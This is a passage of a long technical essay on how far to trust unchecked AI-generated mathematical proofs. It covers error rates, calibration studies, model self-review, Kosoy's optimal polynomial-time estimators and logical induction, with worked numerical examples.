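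| Without a Lean proof | 58 | 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Remarkable, without a Lean proof | 8 | 3 | 37.5% |

A predictor that gives every claim in the batch a 95.2% probability of being correct is calibrated. But a journalist who asks about a remarkable claim needs the error rate for those claims, which is 30%, or 37.5% for those without a Lean proof. If half of all questions are about remarkable claims, 16% of questions are about a claim that is wrong, more than three times the error rate for the batch.

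The gap between 2% and 30% can come from the difficulty of the problems alone. Suppose that whenever the model fails to solve a problem, routine or remarkable, it has a 1% chance of producing a wrong proof that passes the checks. If it solves 33% of the routine problems, it produces about 0.67 such wrong proofs for every 33 correct ones, an error rate of 2%. If it solves only 2.3% of the remarkable problems, it produces about 0.98 for every 2.3 correct ones, an error rate of 30%. The harder the problems are, the larger the share of wrong proofs among those that pass the checks.

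This disadvantage can shrink after publication, because experts read the remarkable claims first. thezvi argues that many mathematicians would love to find a mistake, so the small number of errors found so far is evidence that the proofs are good. This argument is much stronger for manuscripts that experts have checked. Suppose a headline proof has a 30% chance of being wrong, and that if it were wrong, experts would have found the error by now with a probability of 80%. Their silence then reduces the chance that it is wrong to 0.06/0.76, or about 8%. If nobody has opened a 180-page manuscript, the lack of reported errors is no evidence that it is correct. The quasi-Riemann claim has had expert readers. *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026) reports that Alexander Dunn, whose earlier techniques contributed to the work, said in October that he believed the weaker of two manuscripts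 on the claim to be correct, although he and others were still reviewing it.

### Confidence that models state themselves

A reader could also ask a language model how likely a proof is to be correct. Researchers have measured how well such answers match the facts, mostly on questions with known answers. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 very hard questions with short, checkable answers, and mathematics is the largest subject. Phan and colleagues asked each model for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 100%. Most of the models in their first tests were right less than 10% of the time, and the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was more than 70 percentage points. These models are now old. Phan and colleagues also kept only questions that leading models had got wrong, so even a model that is well calibrated on ordinary questions will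 look overconfident on this set.

Training can improve calibration. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues rewarded a model for correct answers and subtracted the squared error of its stated confidence. Like the Brier score, this penalty is smallest on average when the stated confidence equals the frequency of correct answers among problems the model can't tell apart. On a set of mathematics problems, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 0.10, compared with 0.26 for a model rewarded only for correct answers, and it was no less accurate.

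Spiess and colleagues (2025) studied code in *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*. They took a model's confidence either from the probabilities it assigned to its own output or from its answer when asked whether the code was correct. The models were poorly calibrated, and rescaling their confidence helped. But choosing the right scale requires a set of programs already known to be right or wrong, and nobody has a comparable set for new theorems.

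For open conjectures, the nearest substitute is review by another model. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, drew 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics papers and gave OpenAI's models up to three attempts at each. The models proposed 55 proofs and 70 counterexamples, and each was reviewed by a fresh copy of the model that produced it. The reviewers approved 84% of these solutions, including all 17 from the third attempt, which covered the conjectures that had resisted the first two. The third attempt used a stronger model, which may have made fewer mistakes, or may have made mistakes that its own copy didn't notice. No experts checked the solutions, so the 84% approval rate doesn't measure accuracy.

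Several favourable reviews may add little to one if they all miss the same errors. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes a manuscript, written with a language model's help, on a conjecture that two constructions in algebra coincide. After OSVerify found a major error, the model repaired the proof, and three further reviews by OpenAI systems found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof. Suppose a proof has a 30% chance of being flawed and each review catches half of all flaws. If the reviews are independent, three favourable ones reduce the chance of a flaw to about 5%. If all three miss the same flaws, the chance is still about 18%.

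Rejection by a model isn't decisive either. When Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the high-profile October results, its output described the result as "a serious hallucination", according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). If a model responds this way to every astonishing claim, whether or not the proof is correct, its verdict should not change anyone's credence.

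### From settled questions to open ones

A good record on questions with known answers may transfer poorly to open conjectures because the mix of problems is different. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on each of a large group of test questions. 95% of the questions are of a familiar kind, on which it is right 92% of the time, and 5% need a new idea, on which it is right 52% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 90%, so it is calibrated on the group. If half of the open conjectures to which it gives 90% need a new idea, and its accuracy on each kind of problem stays the same, it will be right about only 72% of them.

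Settled questions also differ from open ones in that someone has managed to answer them, while a conjecture that has been open for fifty years has survived many attempts with the standard methods. It can be hard to tell the two groups apart. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list of questions posed by Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs the list, replied that "open" there meant only that he did not know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found existing papers. Counting these as ten successes on open problems would have measured the model's skill at searching the literature.

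A newly stated conjecture can also be easier than it looks because its wording allows unintended cases. Jenne and colleagues found that some of the proposed counterexamples were objects that the conjecture's authors had probably meant to exclude, such as a graph with a single point. Such a counterexample can refute the conjecture as written and still leave the intended question open. Test questions have usually had this kind of ambiguity removed, so a record on them gives little information about how often it arises.

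One attempt to narrow the gap is First Proof, a set of ten research problems with known but unpublished proofs. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that the correctness of such work is hard to establish without expert review. The company at first thought one of its attempts was likely to be correct, but changed its mind after experts and others criticized it. In a second round, experts graded attempts at ten more problems, and at least seven of the problems received at least one passing grade. This is closer to reading an unverified manuscript, because the experts judged whole proofs. But humans had already solved all twenty problems, and twenty is too few to estimate an error rate for the rarest and most surprising results.

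The defence of using such records is that the alternatives are worse. Anyone deciding whether to build on an unchecked proof must take some view of its reliability. Ignoring the record would mean relying on how convincing the manuscript looks, and language models write convincingly whether or not they are right. A rough figure can still guide decisions. If 8.3% of unformalised theorems are wrong and the errors are independent, a new argument that relies on five of them has about a 35% chance of including a wrong one, so checking them first is probably worthwhile. However, Dawid's condition for using a frequency in a single case is hard to meet here, because a theorem is set apart from the rest of the batch by its subject, its fame, its missing Lean proof and the opinion of the first expert to read it.

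Outsiders sometimes have little more than the record to go on. On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that the proof is 1,147 pages long and that a committee of five physicists is withholding it until they are convinced it is correct. Suppose that 90% of the model's 100-page proofs were sound. If every page carried the same independent risk of a fatal error, a 1,147-page proof would be sound only about 30% of the time. The real risk could be lower, because OpenAI may have checked this proof far more carefully than the others, or higher, because the problem is much harder.

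## Optimal polynomial-time estimators as probabilities tied to a distribution

A reader's credence in one of OpenAI's theorems depends on the group of results they compare it with. Kosoy's theory, which is introduced with the licence-plate bet, makes this dependence explicit by defining a mathematical probability relative to a distribution over instances. Kosoy published the theory in 2016, and the 2020 journal version lists Alexander Appel as co-author. *New paper* (2016), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents the theory as a framework for reasoning under logical uncertainty.

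### The definition

A *distributional decision problem* combines a yes-or-no question about instances with a sequence of distributions D₁, D₂, …, where D_k produces instances of size k. The question might be whether a 3-SAT formula is satisfiable, and D_k might be the uniform distribution over formulas with k variables and 4k clauses. As before, T(x) is 1 if the answer for x is yes and 0 if not.

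An *estimator* is a predictor that receives k and x, may toss coins, and runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of k (times a constant). An estimator P is *optimal* if, for every rival estimator Q and every k,

E[(P(k, x) − T(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(k, x) − T(x))²] + ε(k), with x drawn from D_k.

Here E is the average over draws of x and any coin tosses, and ε is *negligible*, meaning that as k grows it eventually falls below 1/k, 1/k² and every other such power. The definition requires that P's mean squared error on random instances of size k exceed that of any other fast algorithm by at most ε. It needs this margin because another algorithm's code can contain the correct answers for any finite number of instances.

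Kosoy derives optimal polynomial-time estimators from ordinary conditional probability. Suppose someone draws a number x, tells us only its remainders on division by 2, 3 and 5, and asks how likely it is to be prime. Among rules that use only these remainders, the one with the lowest mean squared error gives the frequency of primes among numbers with the same remainders. Kosoy replaces this limit on information with a limit on computation. An estimator receives all of x but can use only what it can compute in polynomial time.

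Strictly speaking, the licence-plate bet falls outside the theory, because known algorithms can test whether a number is prime in polynomial time. An optimal estimator for primality must therefore be almost perfect on average. Kosoy suggests that a version of the theory for weaker algorithms could cover the bet, but does not develop it.

### Why the theory uses squared error

Suppose that 70% of a group of instances are true and no fast algorithm can tell the true ones from the false ones. Answering q for every instance gives a mean squared error of 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q², which is lowest at q = 0.7. The mean absolute error is 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q, or 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest at q = 1, so minimising it would mean assigning probability 1 to every instance when only 70% are true.

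A logarithmic penalty also favours 0.7, and it would be infinite for a confident mistake. Squared error stays finite, so an optimal estimator can occasionally answer 1 for a false sentence. Kosoy considers the logarithmic version but reports that it creates other difficulties.

If a fast algorithm could detect a pattern in P's errors, a rival could subtract a small multiple of that pattern from P's answers and get a lower average squared error. This leads to a second condition, which Kosoy interprets as a game. An adversary sees the instance and P's answer, then uses a fast algorithm to choose a stake S, which is positive if it expects P to be too high and negative if it expects P to be too low. The estimator is *inexploitable* if the average of (P − T) × S is negligible for every such adversary with bounded stakes. If P's answers are prices for shares that pay $1 when T is 1, this average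 is the adversary's average profit from selling S shares.

Every inexploitable estimator is optimal. The converse is slightly weaker and requires an *advice string*, extra text that an algorithm receives for each size k, the same for all instances of that size. With a short advice string, every optimal estimator is inexploitable up to a margin of about the square root of the original margin.

Outcome indistinguishability, the later standard that compares real labels with simulated ones, imposes nearly the same condition. Suppose a test accepts instance x with probability a when the label is "true" and with probability b when it is "false". Replacing a simulated label with the real one then changes the test's chance of accepting by (T − P)(a − b), which is an adversary's loss with a stake of a − b. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) considers the extreme case in which the tests include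 all efficient computations, so even a very sceptical scientist could not refute the predictor by observation alone. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) studies how much data such predictors need.

### Rules of probability for estimators

Optimal estimators are approximately calibrated if they have enough advice. If the instances to which P gives a probability between 70% and 80% have total weight α, the frequency of truth among them lies between 0.7 − √(ε/α) and 0.8 + √(ε/α), where ε is a negligible margin. If ε is 0.0001 and α is 1/4, the frequency is between 68% and 82%. If α is also 0.0001, the square root is 1, so any frequency is possible. A similar bound holds for every class of instances that a fast algorithm can recognise, so Kosoy had a form of multicalibration two years before the term appeared.

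Probabilities of mutually exclusive properties can be added. If no instance has both property A and property B, and we have an inexploitable estimator for each, the sum of their outputs is inexploitable for "A or B", because its error is the sum of two errors that no adversary can exploit. But a separately built estimator for "A or B" may output 0.9 on an instance where the other two output 0.3 and 0.4. The theory guarantees only that such conflicts are rare, whereas logical induction requires the prices of each particular set of sentences to be consistent with each other in the limit.

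Kosoy treats conditional probability as the best estimate when instances are drawn only from those with a property L. We can get such an estimate by dividing an inexploitable estimate of "L and T" by one of L and capping any ratio that is too large. The margin grows as L becomes rarer, so if only one instance in 1,000 has the property, the margin is 1,000 times as large.

This partly solves a problem with Kolmogorov's axioms, under which conditioning on a refutable sentence means dividing by zero. Here the divisor is an estimate, which can be well above 0 even when L is false. Suppose an estimator gives a formula a 50% chance of being satisfiable and a 40% chance of having a satisfying assignment in which x₁ is true. The estimate for such an assignment, given that the formula is satisfiable, is 40% divided by 50%, or 80%. This estimate is defined even if the formula has no satisfying assignment.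 Kosoy proves that different optimal estimators nearly agree about such impossible cases on average, provided the estimate for L never falls too close to 0.

Multiplying estimates requires a stronger condition. Suppose we draw x and y separately and want the probability that both are true. The product of two inexploitable estimates is itself inexploitable if one fast algorithm can generate instances like x and another can generate instances like y together with their answers. Kosoy compares the second kind of algorithm to an examiner who knows the answer to a question that the examinee can't easily solve. Without the second algorithm, the true answer for y, which may be hard to compute, could help an adversary predict the error on x. An adversary that can generate its own instances like y with their answers gains nothing from another one. The theorem does not justify the coin-toss estimate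 for Antihydra, because Antihydra's steps are not separate draws.

### A fixed answer with an optimal probability of 1/2

A *one-way function* is easy to compute but hard to invert. Given f(x) for a random x, a fast algorithm has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces it. Much of cryptography relies on such functions, although nobody has proved that they exist.

Let f be a one-way function that never gives two inputs the same output. Each instance reveals f(x) and y, where x and y are random strings of k bits. The question is whether the number of positions in which both strings have a 1 is odd. For x = 1011 and y = 0110, both have a 1 only in the third position, so the answer is yes.

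Since f(x) comes from only one x, the revealed strings determine the answer, and someone with unlimited time could find it by trying every x. Yet an estimator that always answers 1/2 is optimal, with a mean squared error of 1/4.

To see why, suppose a rival has a mean squared error of at most 1/4 − δ. If it guesses "yes" with a probability equal to its estimate, its chance of guessing wrongly is its mean absolute error, which is at most √(1/4 − δ) ≤ 1/2 − δ. So it guesses correctly with a probability of at least 1/2 + δ. By a theorem of Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin, a fast algorithm that did this with a non-negligible δ would give a fast way to invert f. No such way exists if f is one-way, so the rival's advantage must be negligible.

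Always answering 1/2 is also calibrated for a set of numbers half of which are prime, but trial division easily improves on it. For the question about x, no fast algorithm does noticeably better than 1/2, but this depends on how the question describes x. If the generator reveals x instead of f(x), a fast algorithm can count the shared positions, and the optimal estimates become 0 and 1.

### When optimal estimators exist

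Kosoy proves that, with enough advice, an optimal estimator exists for any distributional decision problem, even the halting problem. The estimator receives a time budget t as well as the instance. Its advice contains the short program with the lowest mean squared error within that budget. There may be no algorithm for finding this program, but where there is one, Kosoy suggests treating the advice as the result of a slow computation done beforehand.

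The estimator can also learn which program to use if a fast sampler supplies random instances with their answers. It tries every program up to a certain length on a fresh sample and answers with the one that has the lowest average squared error. In Kosoy's construction, a budget of t = 1,000 allows all 1,023 programs of at most nine bits and a sample of 162 instances. The construction proves that an optimal estimator exists, but it is impractical because hardly any useful program fits into nine bits.

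The sample could come from a sampler that picks each answer first and then generates a formula to match, as Gal and colleagues did for their training data. The resulting estimator would be optimal for the formulas this sampler generates, which may differ from those a user wants to ask about.

Both existence theorems use a weaker margin than the definition above. The margin has to be small only on a weighted average over time budgets, so the estimator can do badly at some budgets.

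Without advice or a sampler, there may be no optimal estimator. Suppose all instances of the same size have the same answer, but the answer may differ between sizes. At each size, either the estimator that always answers 0 or the one that always answers 1 makes no mistakes. An optimal estimator must be nearly as accurate as both at every size, so it must be nearly perfect. If no fast algorithm can be nearly perfect on the problem, no optimal estimator exists.

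A list with one sentence for each size has this form, so an optimal estimator can't keep giving intermediate probabilities to the sentences on the list, even if they are too hard for any fast algorithm to decide. Logical induction is about lists of this kind.

### Two optimal estimators and one input

If P and Q are both inexploitable for the same problem, their average squared difference is negligible. The proof treats P − Q as an adversary's stake. Neither estimator loses more than a negligible amount to this adversary, so the averages of (P − T)(P − Q) and (Q − T)(P − Q) are both close to zero. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the average of (P − Q)². If that average is one millionth, P and Q differ by 0.1 or more only on instances carrying at most one ten-thousandth of the total weight.

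They can therefore disagree completely about one instance. In the one-way function example, suppose y is all zeros. The two strings then share no 1s, so the answer is no, whatever x is. The table compares three estimators for strings of 100 bits.

| Answer when y is all zeros | Answer for every other y | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 − 2.0 × 10⁻³¹ |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 + 5.9 × 10⁻³¹ |

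All three estimators are optimal, although clearly only the second gives the right answer when y is all zeros. The definition of optimality doesn't require choosing the second. A defender of the theory can sensibly reply that a person who notices the zeros should use it, but that advice comes from looking at this particular instance.

Giving the instance more weight doesn't solve the problem. An estimator can answer arbitrarily on every instance of one size and remain optimal, even if the distribution at that size contains only one formula, because changing the margin at a single k can't stop the margin from being negligible. If the same sentence is the only instance at every size, optimal estimates must approach its truth value, since a program that always gives the right answer has no error. The theory then assigns the sentence a probability of 0 or 1 in the limit, but doesn't determine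 what credence to have at any particular size.

### Bets on odd perfect numbers

Kosoy doubts whether "there are no odd perfect numbers" has a meaningful probability, because we don't know when a bet on it would end. Finding an odd perfect number would settle the bet at once. Otherwise, the bet stays open until someone proves there are none, which may never happen.

The delay affects how much we can learn about a credence from a bet, because the price can depend far more on the date of the proof than on whether the claim is true. Suppose someone is 90% confident that there are no odd perfect numbers, expects a proof in 100 years, and could earn 3% interest a year elsewhere. A share that pays $1 when the proof arrives is worth less than 5 cents to them today. If they expected the proof next year, the share would be worth about 87 cents.

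Setting a deadline would change the question, because whether anyone publishes a proof by 2050 depends partly on the progress of mathematicians. Another option is to limit the size of the numbers, since a finite search can decide whether any odd perfect number has k digits or fewer. But this gives a separate sentence for each k. If there are no odd perfect numbers, an estimator that always answers no is optimal. If there is one, the correct answer is yes from some k onwards, and an estimator that always answers yes is optimal. Anyone who knew which estimator was optimal would therefore already know whether the original claim was true.

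This doubt is reasonable if a probability has to be the price of a bet that will pay out. It is less persuasive if credences are for deciding which conjectures to work on, which mathematicians do without waiting for a bet to pay out. Logical induction also assigns prices to sentences that may never be settled.

### One sentence under many distributions

A more general objection is that the same instance can come from many distributions, each with its own optimal estimate. In the one-way function example, the generator produces "yes" and "no" instances about equally often. Suppose a second generator randomly picks "yes" with probability 3/4 or "no" with probability 1/4, then draws pairs of strings until one has that answer. Almost any instance from one generator could also have come from the other, with the same answer. But since fast algorithms can't distinguish the "yes" instances from the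 "no" instances, the optimal estimate is 1/2 for the first generator and 3/4 for the second. Someone who receives f(x) and y without knowing which generator produced them can't use the theory to choose between 1/2 and 3/4.

An estimator doesn't need to change every time the distribution does. Kosoy proves that, with enough advice, an optimal estimator stays optimal when a fast algorithm reweights the instances, although the margin grows if most of them lose their weight. An estimator for a broad distribution can therefore serve many narrower ones. Restricting the instances to a class with a thousandth of the total weight multiplies the margin by 1,000. Restricting them to one string out of 2^k multiplies it by 2^k, which can make the guarantee worthless. The theorem also doesn't cover the change from the first generator to the second, because the new weights depend on answers that no fast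 algorithm can compute.

The better reply is to include the generator in the question. Kosoy constructs a single problem in which each instance contains a string, the program that generated it, and a description of the question about it. The generating program is random, and a particular 20-bit program has a probability of about one in a million. An optimal estimator for this problem would yield an optimal estimator for every problem in a large class that includes 3-SAT with any fast generator. For the same f(x) and y, it could give an estimate of 1/2 with the first generator's code and 3/4 with the second's without contradiction. This fits Hájek's view that conditional probabilities are basic, since the source of a question is part of the evidence about its answer.

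This is a good answer for someone who knows how their question arose. But someone who finds a conjecture in an old notebook has to spread their credence over possible sources, and random programs are not a neutral way to do that. A generator that takes 20 bits to write in one programming language might take 30 in another, which would make it about a thousand times less likely.

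## What logical induction demands of a single sentence

Logical induction, unlike Kosoy's theory, doesn't need a distribution over instances, so it also applies to a conjecture from an old notebook. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a reasoner who sets a price for every sentence of a formal language, revises the prices daily and must buy and sell at them. The prices count as good if no fast trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

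### Traders and a slow list of theorems

Let φ be a sentence, and let P_n(φ) be the price on day n of a share that pays $1 if φ is true. Each day, a program called the *deductive process* adds theorems to a list. In the standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem with a proof of at most n characters in Peano arithmetic, a common set of axioms for the whole numbers. Every theorem appears eventually, but the reasoner has to post a price for it before then.

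A *trader* is an algorithm that takes the day number n and produces a strategy for that day in time polynomial in n. The strategy states how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, depending on the prices so far. This dependence must be continuous, so a tiny change in price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale. (Continuity also allows the market to price sentences about its own prices.)

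Shares in an unproved sentence have no settled value, so a trader's net worth is measured separately in each plausible world. A *world* makes every sentence true or false in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not". It is plausible on day n if it makes every theorem on that day's list true. A trader *exploits* the market if its net worth, across all days and the worlds plausible on each day, has a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

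Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem reaches the list on day 30, the trader's largest possible loss is $14.50, on day 29, when a world in which the sentence is false is still plausible. From day 30 on, every share is worth $1 in every plausible world. The trader is $15 ahead that day and $500 ahead on day 1,000, and the profit keeps growing without limit.

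Traders can also profit from sentences that never get a proof. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once "φ or ψ" has been proved, the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world, although neither sentence will ever pay out. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) contrasts this with a market that pays only on proof, which would only forecast provability. In a logical inductor, an unprovable sentence can keep a price above zero, and in the limit its price and that of its negation add up to $1. This partly answers Kosoy's worry that bets on odd perfect numbers may never be settled.

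### Prices that run ahead of proofs

Most of the theory's results concern efficiently computable sequences of sentences, in which an algorithm can write down the nth sentence in time polynomial in n. If every sentence in such a sequence is a theorem, then P_n(φ_n), the price of the nth sentence on day n, approaches 1. This result is called *provability induction*.

For example, a program might always output 0, 1 or 2, even though the axioms can't prove this for all inputs at once. The nth sentence says that the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2. It is quick to write, but proving it may require running the program, which could take 10^(n−1) days, or 10^19 days for the 20th sentence. A logical inductor must still learn the pattern, and from some point on it prices the nth sentence near $1 by day n.

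To see why, consider a trader who waits until a share in the nth sentence costs less than 95 cents on day n, buys one, waits for the proof and then starts again. The trader never risks more than $1 and makes at least 5 cents each time. If the opportunity came up infinitely often, the profits would have no limit, so it can come up only finitely often. The argument doesn't establish how many times it comes up or when the last time is.

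Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them. Provability induction assumes that every sentence in the sequence is a theorem, so it would apply to OpenAI's October manuscripts only if every claim in them were a theorem. If a few are false, the best price for each claim depends on how well a fast algorithm can pick out the errors.

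*Learning pseudorandom frequencies* covers sequences of sentences that a logical inductor can't settle in time. Suppose the nth sentence says that a certain digit of π is a 7, where the Ackermann function gives the digit's position. The positions begin 3, 7, 61, and the next is far too large to write out in full. A calculation will eventually settle each sentence and send its price to 0 or 1, but the theorem concerns the price on day n, long before that. If the sequence is pseudorandom with frequency 10%, the price on day n approaches 10 cents as n grows.

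A sequence is pseudorandom with frequency 10% if 10% of the sentences are true in every infinite selection that a fast method can make from it, including methods that use the market prices. This resembles Wesley Salmon's requirement that a reference class be homogeneous, but it considers only the divisions that a fast algorithm can make. The frequency can remain at 10% because no fast algorithm can separate the true sentences from the false ones.

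However, the 10% figure depends on the digits of π in the Ackermann positions having no pattern that a fast algorithm could use. Nobody has proved this, or even that 7s make up a tenth of all the digits of π.

### When 50% is right and the record is terrible

Calibration also has a counterpart in the theory. Take an efficiently computable sequence of sentences, each of which the axioms either prove or refute, and let T(φ) be the truth value of φ, 0 or 1. A fast algorithm, which may use the market prices, gives the ith sentence a weight w_i between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to infinity. The average error up to day n is

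[w_1(P_1(φ_1) − T(φ_1)) + … + w_n(P_n(φ_n) − T(φ_n))] / (w_1 + … + w_n).

*Recurring unbiasedness* states that this average comes arbitrarily close to zero again and again. If it converges, it converges to zero.

If the weights pick out the sentences priced at about 80 cents, the theorem becomes a statement about calibration. It also covers other weights, which makes it harder to satisfy by cheating. Suppose only 70 of the 100 sentences that a reasoner prices at 80 cents are true. The reasoner could restore calibration by also pricing 50 obvious truths at 80 cents, since 120 of the 150 sentences would then be true. But weights that pick out only the obvious truths would show an average error of 20 cents.

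The theorem guarantees that the error returns to zero but not that it stays there. Garrabrant and colleagues show why with a sequence they call "clusters". The first cluster contains one sentence, and each later cluster is ten times as large as the one before it. Every sentence in the kth cluster says that the digit of π in the kth Ackermann position is even, so the sentences in a cluster are either all true or all false.

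Someone who can't predict these digits should price each sentence at 50 cents. Suppose the billion sentences in the tenth cluster are all true. They make up just over 90% of the 1,111,111,111 sentences so far, so at least 90% of the sentences priced at 50 cents have turned out true. If they are all false, at most 10% have. The same happens at the end of every cluster, so measured calibration is off by at least 40 percentage points at those moments, however long the record.

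The frequency of truth passes through 50% during each cluster that differs from the one before. If the digits keep changing between odd and even, this happens infinitely often, which is all that recurring unbiasedness requires.

The record contains more than a billion sentences but only ten digits. In a test that drew sentences uniformly from the first 1,111,111,111, the 50% forecasts would look badly miscalibrated. A predictor that always answered with the frequency of truth in that set would pass, but nobody could have chosen that answer without knowing the tenth digit, since the frequency is about 90% or more if that digit is even.

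A trader might try to profit from the long runs by buying a share of every sentence in the tenth cluster. The shares would cost $500 million and either double in value or become worthless. The same bet on the next cluster would cost $5 billion. Because the strategy's possible losses grow without limit, it doesn't count as exploitation even if the trader is lucky.

A fair test would choose a sentence from one cluster, wait until a fast algorithm has had time to compute the digit, and then choose a sentence from a later cluster. By *Unbiasedness from feedback*, the average error on such a selection converges to zero. A stronger version of the theorem on pseudorandom frequencies uses selections with similar waits. If about half of the sentences in every such selection are true, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 50 cents.

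### Three calibrated predictors and a certain profit

Calibration is checked separately for each sentence, so calibrated answers can still contradict each other. Suppose the program that outputs 0, 1 or 2 gives each output equally often, and three predictors each estimate the probability of one output. The predictors for 0 and 2 always give 1/3. The predictor for 1 gives 0.9 on a third of the inputs and 0.05 on the rest. The table shows one way all three can be perfectly calibrated on 900 inputs.

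| | Where the predictor for 1 says 0.9 | Where it says 0.05 | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs | 300 | 600 | 900 |
| Output is 0 | 15 | 285 | 300 |
| Output is 1 | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Output is 2 | 15 | 285 | 300 |
| Sum of the three answers | 1.57 | 0.72 | |
| Trader's profit per input | $0.57 | $0.28 | $0.38 on average |

The output is 1 for 90% of the 300 inputs and 5% of the other 600, and 0 and 2 each occur for 300 of the 900 inputs. These frequencies match the predictor's probabilities. But its probabilities for the three outputs add up to 1.57 on each of the 300 inputs and 0.72 on each of the 600, when they should add up to 1 because exactly one of the outputs must occur.

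When the sum is 1.57, a trader can sell one share of each output for a total of $1.57 and pay out $1 on whichever occurs, for a profit of 57 cents. When the sum is 0.72, the trader can buy one share of each for a total of 72 cents and collect $1, for a profit of 28 cents. The trader profits on every input knowing only that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2.

Multicalibration could correct these predictors if its collection included the inputs on which the predictor for 1 gives 0.9. The output is 0 on only 5% of those 300 inputs, while the predictor for 0 gives 33%. Correcting both groups would give answers of 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05 on the 300 inputs and 0.475, 0.05 and 0.475 on the other 600, and each set adds up to 1. But a contradiction that affected only one input in a million would hardly change any average.

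In a logical inductor, the three prices for input n must add up to nearly $1 on day n once n is large enough. This follows from *affine coherence*, which covers every linear relation between sentences that a fast algorithm can list. For example, if exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, the prices in each group must approach a sum of $3, even if nobody can tell which three are true. If one sentence always implies another, any excess of the first sentence's price over the second's must shrink to zero.

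The prices don't also have to be accurate. A logical inductor may give all three outputs 33 cents until the program finishes, provided there is no pattern a fast trader could use to do better. The trader's profit also takes time to become certain. Until the list of theorems rules them out, there are plausible worlds in which all three sentences are true, and a trader who sold the shares for $1.57 owes $3 in those worlds, a loss of $1.43. To keep the possible loss from growing beyond that, the trader has to wait for one program's output before betting on the next.

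### One sentence, one day

The results so far concern behavior far along a sequence. The price of a single sentence approaches a limit, a property called *convergence*. If the price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limit is 1 if the axioms prove the sentence, 0 if they refute it, and strictly between 0 and 1 if they do neither. The limiting prices of all sentences together obey the laws of probability.

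These results provide little information about a sentence that the axioms can settle. A much simpler reasoner could price every sentence at $0 and raise the price to $1 if a proof appears. It would also reach the correct limit for every provable or refutable sentence, but it would never express a useful degree of confidence before the proof.

The limit is more informative for a sentence that the axioms can't settle, but it doesn't always match what the examples suggest. Suppose it is true but unprovable that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input. The price of each separate case approaches $1 along the sequence, while the price of the general claim settles below $1. Similarly, if Antihydra runs forever and the axioms can't prove it, the price of "Antihydra never halts" will never approach $1, however many steps the deductive process checks. Garrabrant and colleagues give a lower bound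 of C × 2^(−κ) for the limiting price of an unrefuted sentence, where κ is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the sentence and C is a constant whose value they don't give.

The criterion doesn't constrain a sentence's price on any particular day. A logical inductor remains a logical inductor if we change its prices on finitely many days, a property called *closure under finite perturbations*. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of setting every price to 0 on the 23rd day. We could also price "7614829 is prime" at 99 cents every day until day 10^100, long after the proof that 271 divides the number.

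Changing finitely many of a logical inductor's prices leaves it a logical inductor, because exploitation requires unlimited profit. Suppose a trader could exploit the altered prices. Someone could write those finitely many prices into the code of a second trader, which then makes the same trades in the original market. The two traders pay different amounts only on the altered days, so their wealth never differs by more than a fixed sum. The second trader would therefore exploit the original market, which is impossible if that market is a logical inductor.

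The same freedom applies to the three outputs, whose prices may add up to $1.57 on the first trillion inputs.

No computable rule can take any provable sentence and a margin and return a day after which the price stays within that margin of $1, so we can't compute in general how long to wait before trusting a price. With such a rule, we could decide whether an arbitrary sentence is provable by running two searches at once. The first looks for a proof. The second looks for a margin and a day, later than the one the rule returns for that margin, on which the price is still outside the margin. If the sentence is provable, only the first search can succeed. If it isn't, its limiting price is below $1, so the second search eventually succeeds. But no algorithm can decide provability for every sentence, for the same kind of reason that no algorithm solves the halting problem.

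We can calculate a waiting time for a question such as whether one 3-SAT formula is satisfiable, because checking every assignment takes a known number of steps. But by the end of that wait, we have the answer and no longer need a credence. A proof may appear on the list well before any of the theorems about sequences usefully constrains the price. Even when the proof appears, the criterion doesn't force the price to reflect it on the same day.

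### The same digit in different sequences

Garrabrant and colleagues defend using sequences to relate one sentence to many others. Their example is the claim that a program outputs 17 on input 32, which belongs to one sequence that varies the input and another that varies the output. A reasonable price for the claim should fit the patterns in both. This describes well how a mathematician might reason about the claim, but each theorem applies only from some unknown point in its sequence onwards, and the claim might come before that point.

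The choice of sequence also determines the day on which we look at the price. The claim that the 10^100th digit of π is a 7 is the 100th sentence in the sequence about the digits at positions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. No one knows how to compute the nth digit in this sequence in time polynomial in n, so if the digits are pseudorandom, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 10 cents. In the sequence about all the digits, the same claim is sentence number 10^100. An algorithm can compute the nth digit of π in time polynomial in n, so here the prices approach $0 or $1.

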